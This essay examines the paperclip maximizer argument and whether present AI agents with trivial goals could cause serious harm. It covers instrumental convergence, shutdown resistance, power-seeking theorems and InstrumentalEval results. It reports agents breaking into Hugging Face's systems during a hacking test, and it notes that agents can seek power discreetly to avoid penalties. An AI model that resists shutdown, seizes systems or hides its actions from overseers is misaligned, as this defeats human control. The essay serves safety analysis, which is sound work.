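# Whether an AI agent with a trivial goal could cause serious harm

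## The paperclip story and what is in dispute

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). A machine far more intelligent than any person has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and pursues it until it has turned the whole Earth, including humanity, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the example since 2003 to argue that a machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone or being ordered to do harm.

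For most of that time, nobody had a machine that the example could apply to. Now companies sell AI agents. An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. The agents of 2026 are capable but not superintelligent, and much of what people ask them to do is routine. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, whose task was only to pass a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some researchers think the break-in showed the behaviour that the paperclip story describes, while others think the comparison is misleading. They disagree partly because the story has several versions and people use it to support claims of very different strength.

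### The versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) mentions paperclips only twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses them to argue that a machine's motives need not resemble ours. A superintelligence could have making paperclips as its sole goal, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later explains how well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal, so that the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Both passages concern a *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field of thought, including planning and persuasion. Bostrom supposed that the first such system might well have no rival and could thwart anyone who tried to stop it. The story depends on this supposition, because otherwise someone would notice the surplus paperclips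 and turn the machine off early on.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine might not stop even if its goal were fixed at one million paperclips. Suppose the goal gives a score of 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. After making the last one, the machine is almost sure it has finished, but a sensor may have failed, so it assigns a small probability ε to a miscount. If it halts, its expected score is 1 − ε. If it recounts and corrects any error, the probability of a miscount falls to a smaller number δ and its expected score rises to 1 − δ, so it recounts. The same comparison then favours another recount, then better instruments, and in Bostrom's telling a huge computer for working out whether it has failed in some obscure way.

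The argument depends on the score having no penalty for effort, materials or disruption. If each further step carries a penalty c, the machine stops as soon as the gain, ε − δ, falls below c. Bostrom allows for this by making an exception for machines whose goal penalizes strategies with very wide effects on the world.

John Danaher, reviewing the book's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), considers two other repairs. One is to give the machine a range, say 800,000 to 1.5 million clips, but it still could not be certain that its total was within the range, just as it could not be certain of an exact number. The other is to let it stop once it is 95% sure. Bostrom answers that the machine might not choose a way of reaching 95% that people would find natural. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this, because it is unclear how far-fetched a possibility can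 be and still count in an argument about superintelligence. His hesitation seems right. The endless recount follows from the goal as stated, whereas Bostrom's answer about 95% shows only that a harmful route exists. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), add that vast investments are less worthwhile when time horizons are short and goals take few resources to fulfil. Most errands that people give to agents today appear to fit that description.

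A related story involves a mathematical problem instead of a product. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested that a machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which names Minsky only as the possible source, describes a machine that turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. The goal is a single answer, so the destruction can't be blamed on programmers forgetting to set an upper limit. It results from what the machine does to find the answer, and it happens before the answer is found.

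Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, uses a simpler errand, fetching coffee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping advanced AI safe, quotes Russell's line in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast conversation published by MIRI: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A sufficiently intelligent robot told only to bring coffee has a reason to keep people from switching it off. This version needs no factories or extra matter and covers only one step of the larger story, resistance to shutdown, so it is the easiest version to compare with existing machines.

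In the same conversation, Yudkowsky says that as far as he knows he came up with the paperclip example first, but that it could have been Bostrom. The earliest known public mention is Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. These dates do not settle who thought of it first, because Bostrom must have written the paper before he presented it.

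Yudkowsky's version of the story was a reply to people who felt that humans should not stand in the way of smarter minds, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He worried that a powerful AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", an arbitrary rule for scoring outcomes, and that the top score might happen to go to a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Nobody in this version asks for paperclips, and he says the factory was added as people retold the story. *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives the two readings their technical names. In an outer alignment failure, humans fail to give the AI the correct goal. In an inner alignment failure, they give it one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them.

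A user's request that an agent book a class fits Bostrom's factory version. The request is trivial, and any danger lies in how the agent carries it out. In Yudkowsky's version, the request might be as weighty as a cure for a disease, but the machine pursues something trivial instead. An agent that does damage while working hard at a small job is therefore evidence about the mistake in goal design that Bostrom describes, and much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's random goal.

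### Harm without malice

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was predicting that anyone would build such a machine. Yudkowsky says that no researcher at a company like Google would be foolish enough to give an AI this goal, and that such orders belong in Hollywood scripts, where the plot needs somebody to be stupid. Bostrom has called the paperclips a stand-in for a wider class of failures, in which a system does what people asked and things go well at first. The LessWrong entry, as it stood in 2020, says the goal was chosen because hardly anyone would ever implement it and because it carries none of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning wars. If a machine built to win wars killed everyone, readers would blame the goal's violence. The paperclip example leads them instead to the danger of great power serving any goal that gives human life no weight.

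Stories of orders that backfire, such as the legends of King Midas and the genie, are much older than the paperclip story. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas in the field, lists Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines must serve people and guard them from harm. They interfere with every part of human life and lobotomize those who resist. Williamson's machines carry a benevolent purpose too far, whereas the AI in the paperclip story has no benevolent purpose. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, a later entry with a name closer to Yudkowsky's molecular shapes, concludes that even an AI "designed competently and without malice" could destroy humanity.

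The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes at length, objects that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and asks why a clever robot would want to take over the world. This is a good objection to stories about machines that crave power, but it is weaker here because Bostrom and Yudkowsky start from much the same premise: intelligence brings no particular goal with it. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. Their machine takes over without any desire for domination, because means such as resources and continued operation are useful for very different goals (*instrumental convergence*). To refute the story, a critic has to dispute instrumental convergence, the machine's power, or the assumption that the machine gives weight to nothing but its goal.

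### Trivial goals and two kinds of narrowness

A *trivial goal* is one that is harmless in itself and unimportant, such as making paperclips, booking a class or passing a test. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only as a means to a final goal. For Russell's robot, delivering the coffee is a final goal and staying switched on is an instrumental one. A *maximizer* is an agent that always takes the action it expects to score highest on its goal, regardless of anything else. An agent can have a trivial goal without being a maximizer. For example, a person who needs ten paperclips buys a box and stops there.

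*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, and researchers measure it task by task. An agent's *reach* is everything it can affect through the access people gave it and the access it gains on its own. A mediocre agent with the administrator's password to a hospital's records has more reach than a brilliant one on a computer without a network connection.

The word "narrow" causes the most confusion. In one sense, it describes a system skilled in a single field. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it this way when they cite the leading chess programs as goal-directed "narrow AI", and Bostrom denied that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a superintelligence partly because it was smart only at chess. Systems can be more or less narrow in this sense. Yudkowsky recounts that DeepMind's AlphaGo could learn only the board game Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned both Go and chess with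 one architecture.

In the other sense, the task is narrow but the system performing it is general. An agent that books a class runs on a model that can also write software, read contracts and compose emails, even though the user has not asked for those things. A chess program can output only chess moves, so it cannot affect anything beyond the game, however single-mindedly it plays. A general agent told to win at chess may be able to find the file that stores the position and move its opponent's queen. That would be *specification gaming*, which means meeting the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose, and it takes skills that have nothing to do with chess. Most agents in the present debate are narrow only in their tasks, so calling them narrow does not show that they are safe.

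*Serious harm* means large but bounded damage to people, money, data or infrastructure, from which society recovers. Extinction is a separate, far more severe category. Bostrom contrasts malignant failures, which in Grace's summary involve human extinction, with the many failures in which the AI does not do much. A malignant failure presupposes a great deal of success, since somebody must first build an agent of unprecedented competence. Bostrom has little vocabulary for harms between these two classes, such as an agent wiping a company's customer records, and the argument about the agents of 2026 is mostly about cases of that size.

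### Three claims

People who invoke the paperclip maximizer may be asserting any of the following:

1. A superintelligent maximizer with a trivial goal would be fatal to humanity.
2. Present AI agents are small versions of that machine.
3. Present AI agents can do serious but bounded harm.

The claim about superintelligence is conditional, so it can be true even if every existing agent is weak and harmless. Yudkowsky held it in 2018 while saying that AIs were "not really in the game yet" in real situations that demand generality. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, likewise says that pointing to a long-term risk does not mean calling superintelligence imminent. Neither the blunders nor the break-ins of current systems therefore settle whether the claim is true.

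The claim that present agents are small versions of the paperclip maximizer is about why they act as they do. It could be true even if superintelligence never arrives, or if people find a way to control it. It could also be true of agents that never hurt anybody. For example, an agent in a sealed test might gather access it did not need and resist shutdown for the sake of a trivial score, without affecting anything outside the test.

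An agent can do serious harm without being a maximizer. An agent with permission to delete files may misread an instruction and delete the wrong ones, and if those files ran a payment system, the damage would be large. The damage in an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in is therefore evidence about whether agents can do serious harm. Judging whether those agents resemble the maximizer requires looking at why they acted.

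Objections, too, can work against one claim but not another. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson once told Harris that if an AI made too many paperclips he would unplug it or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine himself inside the box, smarter than the person outside with the gun, and ask whether he would give that person cause to shoot. The reply is a strong defence of the claim about superintelligence, but it applies only to a machine smarter than the people controlling it. Unplugging the machine is still a reasonable answer to the idea that today's agents could wipe out humanity, but it doesn't prevent serious harm if an agent deletes the records before anyone can unplug it.

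Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold the strongest form of the claim about superintelligence. Harris (2025), in *Can We Survive AI?*, presents them as believing that superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. The comparison between present agents and the maximizer appeals mostly to researchers who look for early signs of the larger danger. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that matches thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with similar patterns that have already caused serious harm, comes close to making this comparison. Supporters of the claim about bounded harm tend to be people who test agents or defend computer networks, but a critic who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can also accept it.

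## How a trivial goal could lead to drastic action

The argument behind the paperclip story has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent agent could have a trivial one (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation (instrumental convergence).
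3. The agent is a maximizer, with no other values to restrain it.
4. The agent can overcome anyone who tries to stop it.
5. Therefore an agent with a trivial goal takes the resources that people need and removes the people who might interfere.

All four premises must be true of the same agent at the same time. The conclusion doesn't follow for a powerful agent that cares about several things, or for a single-minded agent that people can easily stop. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" means existential risk), a 2024 survey of a longer version of the argument, calls it "suggestive but not watertight".

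### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates orthogonality with a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

The best objection is that a possible goal need not be a likely one. Gallow points out that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as its goal than any of the countless other goals it might have had. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that language models already understand a good deal of morality. He discusses Russell's scenario in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would do this if it were that superintelligence. It answered that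 it would not and gave the obvious moral reasons.

A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent will do with tools and a long task. But the paperclip argument is compatible with much of this objection. In Bostrom's factory version, the agent wants exactly what people asked for, so the argument doesn't depend on the goal being strange. The premise only has to rule out that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that paperclips are not worth it. Gallow accepts this modest claim for the sake of argument and looks for the weakness in a later step.

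### Useful means and likely behaviour

Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that one can predict some of what an agent will seek without knowing its final goal. Bostrom listed survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, each of which raises the chance of success for a wide range of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example from Atari games, where a player that wants to finish the game and one that is merely curious both do better by not dying.

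Gallow and Thorstad both object that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goal with the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his projects, but he does not try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that a prediction of catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue such means so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

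The two examples challenge different premises. The scruples in Thorstad's example are a second set of values, which a maximizer lacks by definition, so his example challenges the third premise. Gallow's reason applies to a maximizer too. If an agent's only goal is to bring a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving its own mind would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

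Gallow also considers the harder case, in which nobody knows the agent's goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible state of the world a random number for how much she wants it, favouring no state over another. He then asks which choices would be rational for her. In a single choice between any two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. Beyond that simple case, he finds three biases.

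When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, and the values of states are drawn from a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act that could lead to many different states is an average over all of them, and averages tend to be middling. An act with one sure result may have a very high or very low value, so it is the best option more often. The difference can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

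Sia also tends to favour choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day she must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will usually wait.

The third bias is towards the agent keeping her desires. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two results she prefers, while if she changes them, she knows which result her new self will pick. If the values she places on results are random, she is comparing the better of two random values with a single one. When all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

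Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for having further choices can even work against survival. In a game he describes, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if Sia survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia who commits to a whole plan in advance will probably play roulette. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

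Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of this argument. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can choose from. If one path leaves open every option that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first path. If the first path extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still bring about whatever would have happened had it died, by doing nothing. An agent with random goals may also accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain a more powerful position.

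Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow allows Sia to care about how a result comes about, so Sia might prefer being dead to being alive and idle. Tarsney treats these as the same outcome if the rest of the world is the same. Tarsney's description seems to better fit a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips.

Tarsney acknowledges that his result has limits. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the ability to bring about the few good ones. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't predict its choice. Tarsney thinks the result is most informative about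 agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and that it may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky even for the strongest.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known mathematical results on this question are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s, in Thorstad's simplified notation, as

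Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V\*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan starting at s, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well by many different standards.

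The theorems compare states by shuffling the rewards among them. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and it is rewarded only for where it ends up. If we shuffle four different rewards among these four outcomes in every possible way, "off" gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles, so staying on is best in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options after one move include a copy of the options after another, at least as many shuffles favour the first move as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves no options, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

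Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics, but he objects first to the step from avoiding shutdown to harming people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. But an agent might keep its options open to save whales or drink green tea. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent already bent on taking over hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why an agent would want to take over.

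Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how states are counted. He replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the top reward lands in Dreamland nine times out of twelve, so most reward functions now favour going in. If dangerous agents can be lured into Dreamland, designers have an easy fix for the threat. If a clever agent would instead see that the nine states are all alike and ignore how many there are, we have no reason to expect the number of states to decide its attitude to shutdown.

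Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling rewards tells us about other possible agents, not the actual one. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the shuffled versions of him would be criminals. That doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training, though imperfect, doesn't assign an agent's values at random either.

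This last objection seems to me the most serious one for anybody who uses the theorems to forecast the behaviour of trained systems.

When an agent's trivial goal is known, however, the effect of shutdown on its score is clear without the theorems. If the score rises with every paperclip the agent makes, shutdown leaves it with a lower score than it could have reached. But shutdown makes no difference to the score if it depends only on one errand that the agent has certainly finished.

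### Keeping the same goal

Of Bostrom's five means, Gallow's analysis gives the most support to keeping the same goal, but this one is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent is not irrational if it drops its goal. Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She hasn't failed to pursue a goal, because by Tuesday she no longer has it. They claim only that rationality about means permits an agent to abandon its goal, not that AI systems will do so.

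A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake when she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall then and is passing up something she needs to get one.

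Another participant separates two kinds of agent. One judges every future state by the goal it has now, and so protects that goal. The other judges each future state by whatever goal it will have at the time, and would like to give itself goals so easy that it always meets them. Southan grants that people may well build the kind that protects its goals, but says this would have to follow from facts about how they build AI, not from instrumental rationality alone. That is a fair objection to predictions about wholly unknown minds, but it does little to weaken the paperclip maximizer example, which stipulates that the agent judges the future by its present goal.

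### Maximizers and pseudo-agents

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether real systems would satisfy it. Choosing the best of all possible actions takes more computation than any physical machine can do, so nothing that exists is a perfect maximizer. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it *pseudo-agents*. People and thermostats are both examples.

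She pictures a spectrum of systems. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. A system far along the spectrum upgrades the house, buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. She imagines a household robot near the other end, made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably, but because no part of it searches for new ways to get a tidy house, it would not discover that locking the family out would work.

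One reply is that these looser agents will become more like maximizers over time. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. It might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Philosophers call this a coherence argument. Grace accepts that there is some pressure towards consistency but doubts that it reliably produces a maximizer. An agent might correct one inconsistency and leave the cycle in place. For example, it might decide that oranges are worth the same as pears but still prefer pears to apples. Tarsney, whose proofs assume a maximizer, is also sceptical of coherence arguments.

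A more practical reply is that companies want goal-directed systems because a customer can name a result and leave the strategy to the machine. Grace answers that these customers don't want the damage a maximizer would do, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which are only weakly goal-directed but plausibly more valuable than they would be if they zealously optimized for something. But Grace expects the market to favor systems with more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

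The premise is also weaker if the agent cares about other things, even if it wants power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners. For an agent with a trivial goal, a small weight on other people's interests could be enough to prevent drastic action, because the goal is worth so little. The premise therefore looks weak as a general forecast, though experiments are needed to determine whether particular models behave like maximizers under pressure.

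### Limited goals and unlimited means

A small goal doesn't always limit an agent to small means. In Bostrom's example, a maximizer with a target of a million paperclips recounts them endlessly to become surer that it has succeeded. The target limits how many paperclips count as success, but not the resources the maximizer may use to increase its certainty.

A time limit helps more, provided it sets a fixed deadline. Gallow is right that an agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible has no time for detours on the way to the shop. But after delivery, a maximizer still can't be certain that it brought the right carton, and if it made a mistake, a replacement now is better than a replacement later. It therefore has a reason to keep checking. If the order is instead to bring milk within the next ten minutes, that reason disappears when the time is up, because nothing the agent does afterwards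 can change whether the milk arrived on time.

A goal that repeats can also restrain an agent. Suppose a machine must make exactly a million paperclips every year. If it seized a power station to recount this year's clips, people might shut the factory, which would ruin next year's total. After a few thousand recounts, the chance of trouble is surely greater than the chance of an undetected error, so the machine does better by leaving the power station alone. This reasoning fails if the machine is so powerful that provoking people carries no risk for it.

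"As quickly as possible" tells the agent to maximize speed, which is different from setting a time limit. In Russell's cancer scenario, the agent gives everyone tumours for the sake of speed. A real deadline still leaves dangers. Ten minutes is too short to build a huge computer but long enough to break into a shop's ordering system or delete a file that is in the way. If the agent's actual goal is a record showing that the milk arrived on time, it can still tamper with the record after the deadline.

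AI Impacts doubts that tightly limited goals will be common, arguing that systems with very constrained behaviour are unlikely to be valuable. That may be true of systems that run a company, but it is less convincing for the errands people now give to agents, such as booking a class before Friday. These errands are useful even though they are small and soon finished.

### The chance of being stopped

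The last premise is that nobody can stop the agent. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. People opposing an AI system would have the best technology of the day, including other AI systems. Greater intelligence may also bring little advantage in some tasks. For example, no machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses. Intelligence is only one source of power, and a new system may start with little money, few allies and no legal standing. Defenders of the premise answer that a system far more capable than people could invent decisive technologies quickly, or could gain power gradually by consistently making better decisions.

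How powerful an agent must be before drastic action is worthwhile depends on how much it stands to gain. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to make exactly a million paperclips and is 99.9% sure that its count is right. It could stop there, or it could seize a company's computers and sensors to check the count better, which would make it 99.999% sure. If people stop the seizure, they scrap the paperclips and the agent fails. The agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and nothing else matters to it.

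Let q be the chance that people stop it. Halting now has an expected score of 0.999. Seizing the computers has an expected score of (1 − q) × 0.99999. The seizure is better only if

q < 1 − 0.999/0.99999 ≈ 0.00099

or about 0.1%. The agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure of getting past every guard, administrator and police force that might object. Even a perfect check would hardly change the answer, because an agent that already has a 99.9% chance of success can gain at most another 0.1%. So when the job is nearly done, the argument for drastic action requires overwhelming capability.

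The result changes when the agent expects to fail. Suppose it faces a task that is almost certainly impossible by permitted means, with one chance in 100,000 of success. Breaking into another system would raise the chance to 5% if nobody intervened. Even if people would stop it 98 times out of 100, breaking in gives a 0.1% chance of success overall, a hundred times better than playing fair. This agent does not need to be powerful, since it has almost nothing to lose. With an intermediate case added, the invented numbers are:

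| Chance of success by permitted means | Chance after drastic action, if nobody stops it | Drastic action pays if the chance of being stopped is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.999% | about 0.1% |
| 60% | 90% | about 33% |
| 0.001% | 5% | about 99.98% |

Tarsney similarly concludes, in general terms, that most maximizers would be tempted by near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or they stand to lose a lot by seeking it. The bottom row matters for current agents because some of the July 2026 test tasks were impossible.

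The calculation assumes that the agent loses no points for crossing a boundary. Suppose instead that it loses k points whenever it breaks into a system, whether or not it succeeds or anyone notices. In the impossible task, the break-in adds just under 0.001 to the expected score, so a k of 0.001 is enough to deter it. If the break-in had a 90% chance of not being stopped and then a 90% chance of success, it would add about 0.81, and k would have to be larger than that. An agent that treats the boundary as fixed, whatever the reward, does not weigh the penalty against the gain.

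If the penalty for an action depends on someone noticing it, the agent can reduce the penalty by hiding what it has done. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar problem in training, where developers who penalize the power-seeking they observe may inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly, or in situations that nobody monitors closely.

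## Whether today's AI agents pursue goals in that way

Bostrom's machine has its goal from the start, as a formula that scores outcomes. Nobody writes such a formula into the language models that run AI agents in 2026. These models learn to imitate human text, then to pass automatic checks, and they get their instructions only when someone uses them. Whether the resulting agent behaves like a maximizer depends on the habits it learned in training, which researchers have begun to measure.

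### How an agent gets its goal

Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of human writing. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a ransom note, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models at this stage are not optimizers and that someone has to train them to act as optimizers. Developers usually then train the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

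Then comes *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against tests. In symbols, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise

J(θ) = E[f(y, y\*)]

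where y is the model's answer, y\* is the correct one, f is the checker's score, and E is the average over problems and attempts. This is maximization, but it is the training process that maximizes. The finished model need not have a high f as its final goal. It may only have picked up habits that earned points, such as checking its work or, if the tests were sloppy, writing code that passes them without solving the problem.

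An AI agent receives its instructions after it has been trained. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which the company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. A few lines of text told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Those lines did not change the model itself, and with different ones it would have acted as a tutor or a travel agent.

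An agent's trivial goal is usually a sentence someone typed, and the agent's earlier training determines how single-mindedly it pursues it. This makes today's agents hard to compare with Bostrom's machine, in which the goal and the drive to pursue it are the same thing.

### The argument from imitation

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, a guest essay co-written by Peter Salib and published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, argues that training on human text weakens the classic argument that an AI would pursue a trivial goal at humanity's expense. According to the essay, that argument treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for humanity, whereas a model that learns by imitation picks up roughly human goals along with human ways of reasoning. The essay adds that, on the classic view, models should have done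 more maximizing as they reasoned better, and that this had not happened. It says it is hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 using up the world to obsessively recount a pile of paperclips.

They also doubt that an AI would want to improve itself without limit, one of the means on Bostrom's list. Salib had argued in 2024 that an AI building a more powerful successor could not be sure the successor would share its goals, which is the same risk people now face in building AI.

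The argument about imitation works well against Yudkowsky's version of the story, in which the goal is random, but less well against Bostrom's, in which people choose it. A model that imitates people can also still behave badly. Human writing contains many traders who lie to their suppliers, and a model that acts as a ruthless shopkeeper may be imitating them. The essay accepts much of this, and points out that humans are fairly well-aligned yet still cause harm ranging from petty crime to global war, mostly by competing for scarce resources.

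Their more important caveat concerns reinforcement learning. Reasoning models first learn by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. AI Frontiers compares this second phase to the training of AlphaZero, the board-game system, which found strategies that looked alien to human players. If imitation made models behave more like humans, reinforcement learning may reverse that. Developers now use it widely, so the caveat applies to many of the systems called agents in 2026.

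### What reinforcement learning did to one model

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, introduces InstrumentalEval to test this worry. It has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model writes an answer to each task, and a second AI model, the judge, scores the answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour in question. The *instrumental rate* is the share of tasks that score 0.5 or more.

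Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the test on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers had released checkpoints, or snapshots saved during training. They compared 16 checkpoints, with GPT-4o as the judge. One came after supervised fine-tuning, and one after a stage that taught the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the last of these was the finished model.

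| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Finished model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Between fine-tuning and the end of training, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on thirteen tasks and started giving them on three. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training, though the researchers tested only those two points. They suggest that a checker for mathematics or code gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, and that long training may narrow the model's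 behaviour towards whatever the checker rewards.

This counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but it is a small result. With 76 tasks, each one moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Disagreement between the judges is a bigger problem. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers, the two judges agreed on 68.75% of them on average, on 88% for the finished model, and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers call this agreement moderate and warn against taking the absolute rates at face value.

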